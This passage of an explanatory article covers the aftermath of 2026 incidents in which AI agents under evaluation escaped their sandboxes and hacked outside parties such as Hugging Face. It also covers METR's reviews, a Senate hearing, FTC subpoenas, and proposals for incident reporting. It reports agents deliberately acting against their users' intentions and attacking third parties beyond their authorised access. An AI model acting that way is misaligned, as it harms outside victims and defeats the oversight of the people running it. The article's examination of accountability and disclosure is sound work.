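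Hugging Face's records could provide a further check. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker, the first of them on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues date the agents' first working Hugging Face credentials to 10 July. An investigator with access to both sets of records could find out whether early probing explains the difference, as it might.

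### The reviews that are still missing

Anthropic's agreement with METR could allow a fuller investigation. As Anthropic described it in July, METR's review includes access to all the transcripts and permission to run the models involved, which OpenAI's reviewers did not have for the main model. METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the detailed accounts of those incidents still come mainly from Anthropic.

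METR does not appear to have published a review of AISI's test either. AISI and Anthropic have both studied how Mythos 5 behaved in the test, but neither is well placed to judge how they divided their responsibilities beforehand.

METR also tests models, so it had to check its own evaluations. On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them, and promised a more detailed update. The initial result is weak reassurance because Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

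The same post disclosed two attacks on METR itself. In March, hackers stole a key for using public AI models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, others probed its systems while a public tool had a flaw that could have exposed some sensitive model data. METR believes nobody took that data. An outside reviewer needs access to unpublished transcripts, but each organisation that holds them is another target for hackers.

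### The Senate hearing and the FTC inquiry

Public authorities can demand evidence that a company would rather not share. Common Dreams quotes two experts who argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general have shown interest. But as far as the experts know, everyone who has examined the incident had OpenAI's consent.

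Senator Josh Hawley tried to get more information through Congress. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that he sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October. Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the evaluations continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. He also complained that the outside reviewers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about that model.

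On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators heard from METR's president, Chris Painter, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, among others. The witnesses could explain the findings and the wider risks, but not why OpenAI's staff had restarted the tests.

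*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Painter called for more public disclosure of unwanted behaviour by agents and of how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

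Senator Andy Kim warned that many incidents may never become public, and there is some evidence for his concern. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving sandbox escapes. METR compiled the report partly from unpublished information that four large developers had volunteered. These incidents didn't necessarily harm outsiders, but they show that developers had seen related behaviour before the July disclosures.

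The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has stronger powers than a voluntary reviewer. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also names METR in its headline, so METR, which itself investigates AI companies, may have to answer the agency's questions.

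The FTC later sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency also plans to seek testimony from senior executives. The subpoenas and testimony could cover the staff decisions that METR's review left out.

The inquiry may still not produce a full public account of the intrusions. Keith (2026) explains in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC's authority concerns unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. But the direct victims were mostly companies and programmers, and the request for marketing material suggests the agency is partly interested in what the developers promised their customers. The agency also normally keeps the documents it collects confidential.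 When it confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

### How much should a company disclose?

OpenAI's prompt disclosure in July helped uncover other intrusions by leading Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape in May, other developers might have searched sooner. An earlier announcement might not have prevented AISI's incident, since AISI went ahead with its test even after the July announcement.

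Fortune (2026) points out that when a company discloses an incident, the public still has to trust it to disclose the next one, and nothing guarantees that it will. Google's silence supports this objection, because the fault at Irregular was public knowledge by August and Google would have revealed no new weakness by saying that it was affected.

Some details of an intrusion need protection, but this rarely justifies hiding that it took place. Naming a victim can embarrass it or attract other hackers, and a transcript may contain its passwords or customers' data. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for this reason, but described the attacks without naming the companies. A company can also hold back the details of a software flaw until the supplier has fixed it.

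Fear of punishment is a harder problem. Senator Hawley drew on the METR and Redwood review in his letter, so OpenAI gave him material for an investigation by admitting outside reviewers. The FTC sent its first reported subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published some of the most detailed accounts. Other companies may conclude that saying little is safer. However, those two companies also had some of the most serious incidents, so they might have been investigated anyway.

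Voluntary reviewers need companies to invite them back. A reviewer with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about losing access.

The two experts quoted by Common Dreams propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. One model from aviation is America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. People suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence, though they can still prove their case by other means. A separate programme lets pilots report their own mistakes confidentially. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty, but the programme does not protect deliberate violations or crimes.

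Similar rules would suit AI tests if they rewarded prompt reporting rather than secrecy. A developer or evaluator could tell the victim as soon as it confirmed an intrusion, give the authorities a confidential report within days, and publish an edited account once the victim had secured its systems. Regulators could count an honest early report in the reporting company's favour when deciding on penalties, while the victim kept its right to compensation. Another article in Common Dreams calls for Congress to require incident reporting. Without such a requirement, a company that reports promptly may attract more scrutiny than one that waits for a journalist to find out.
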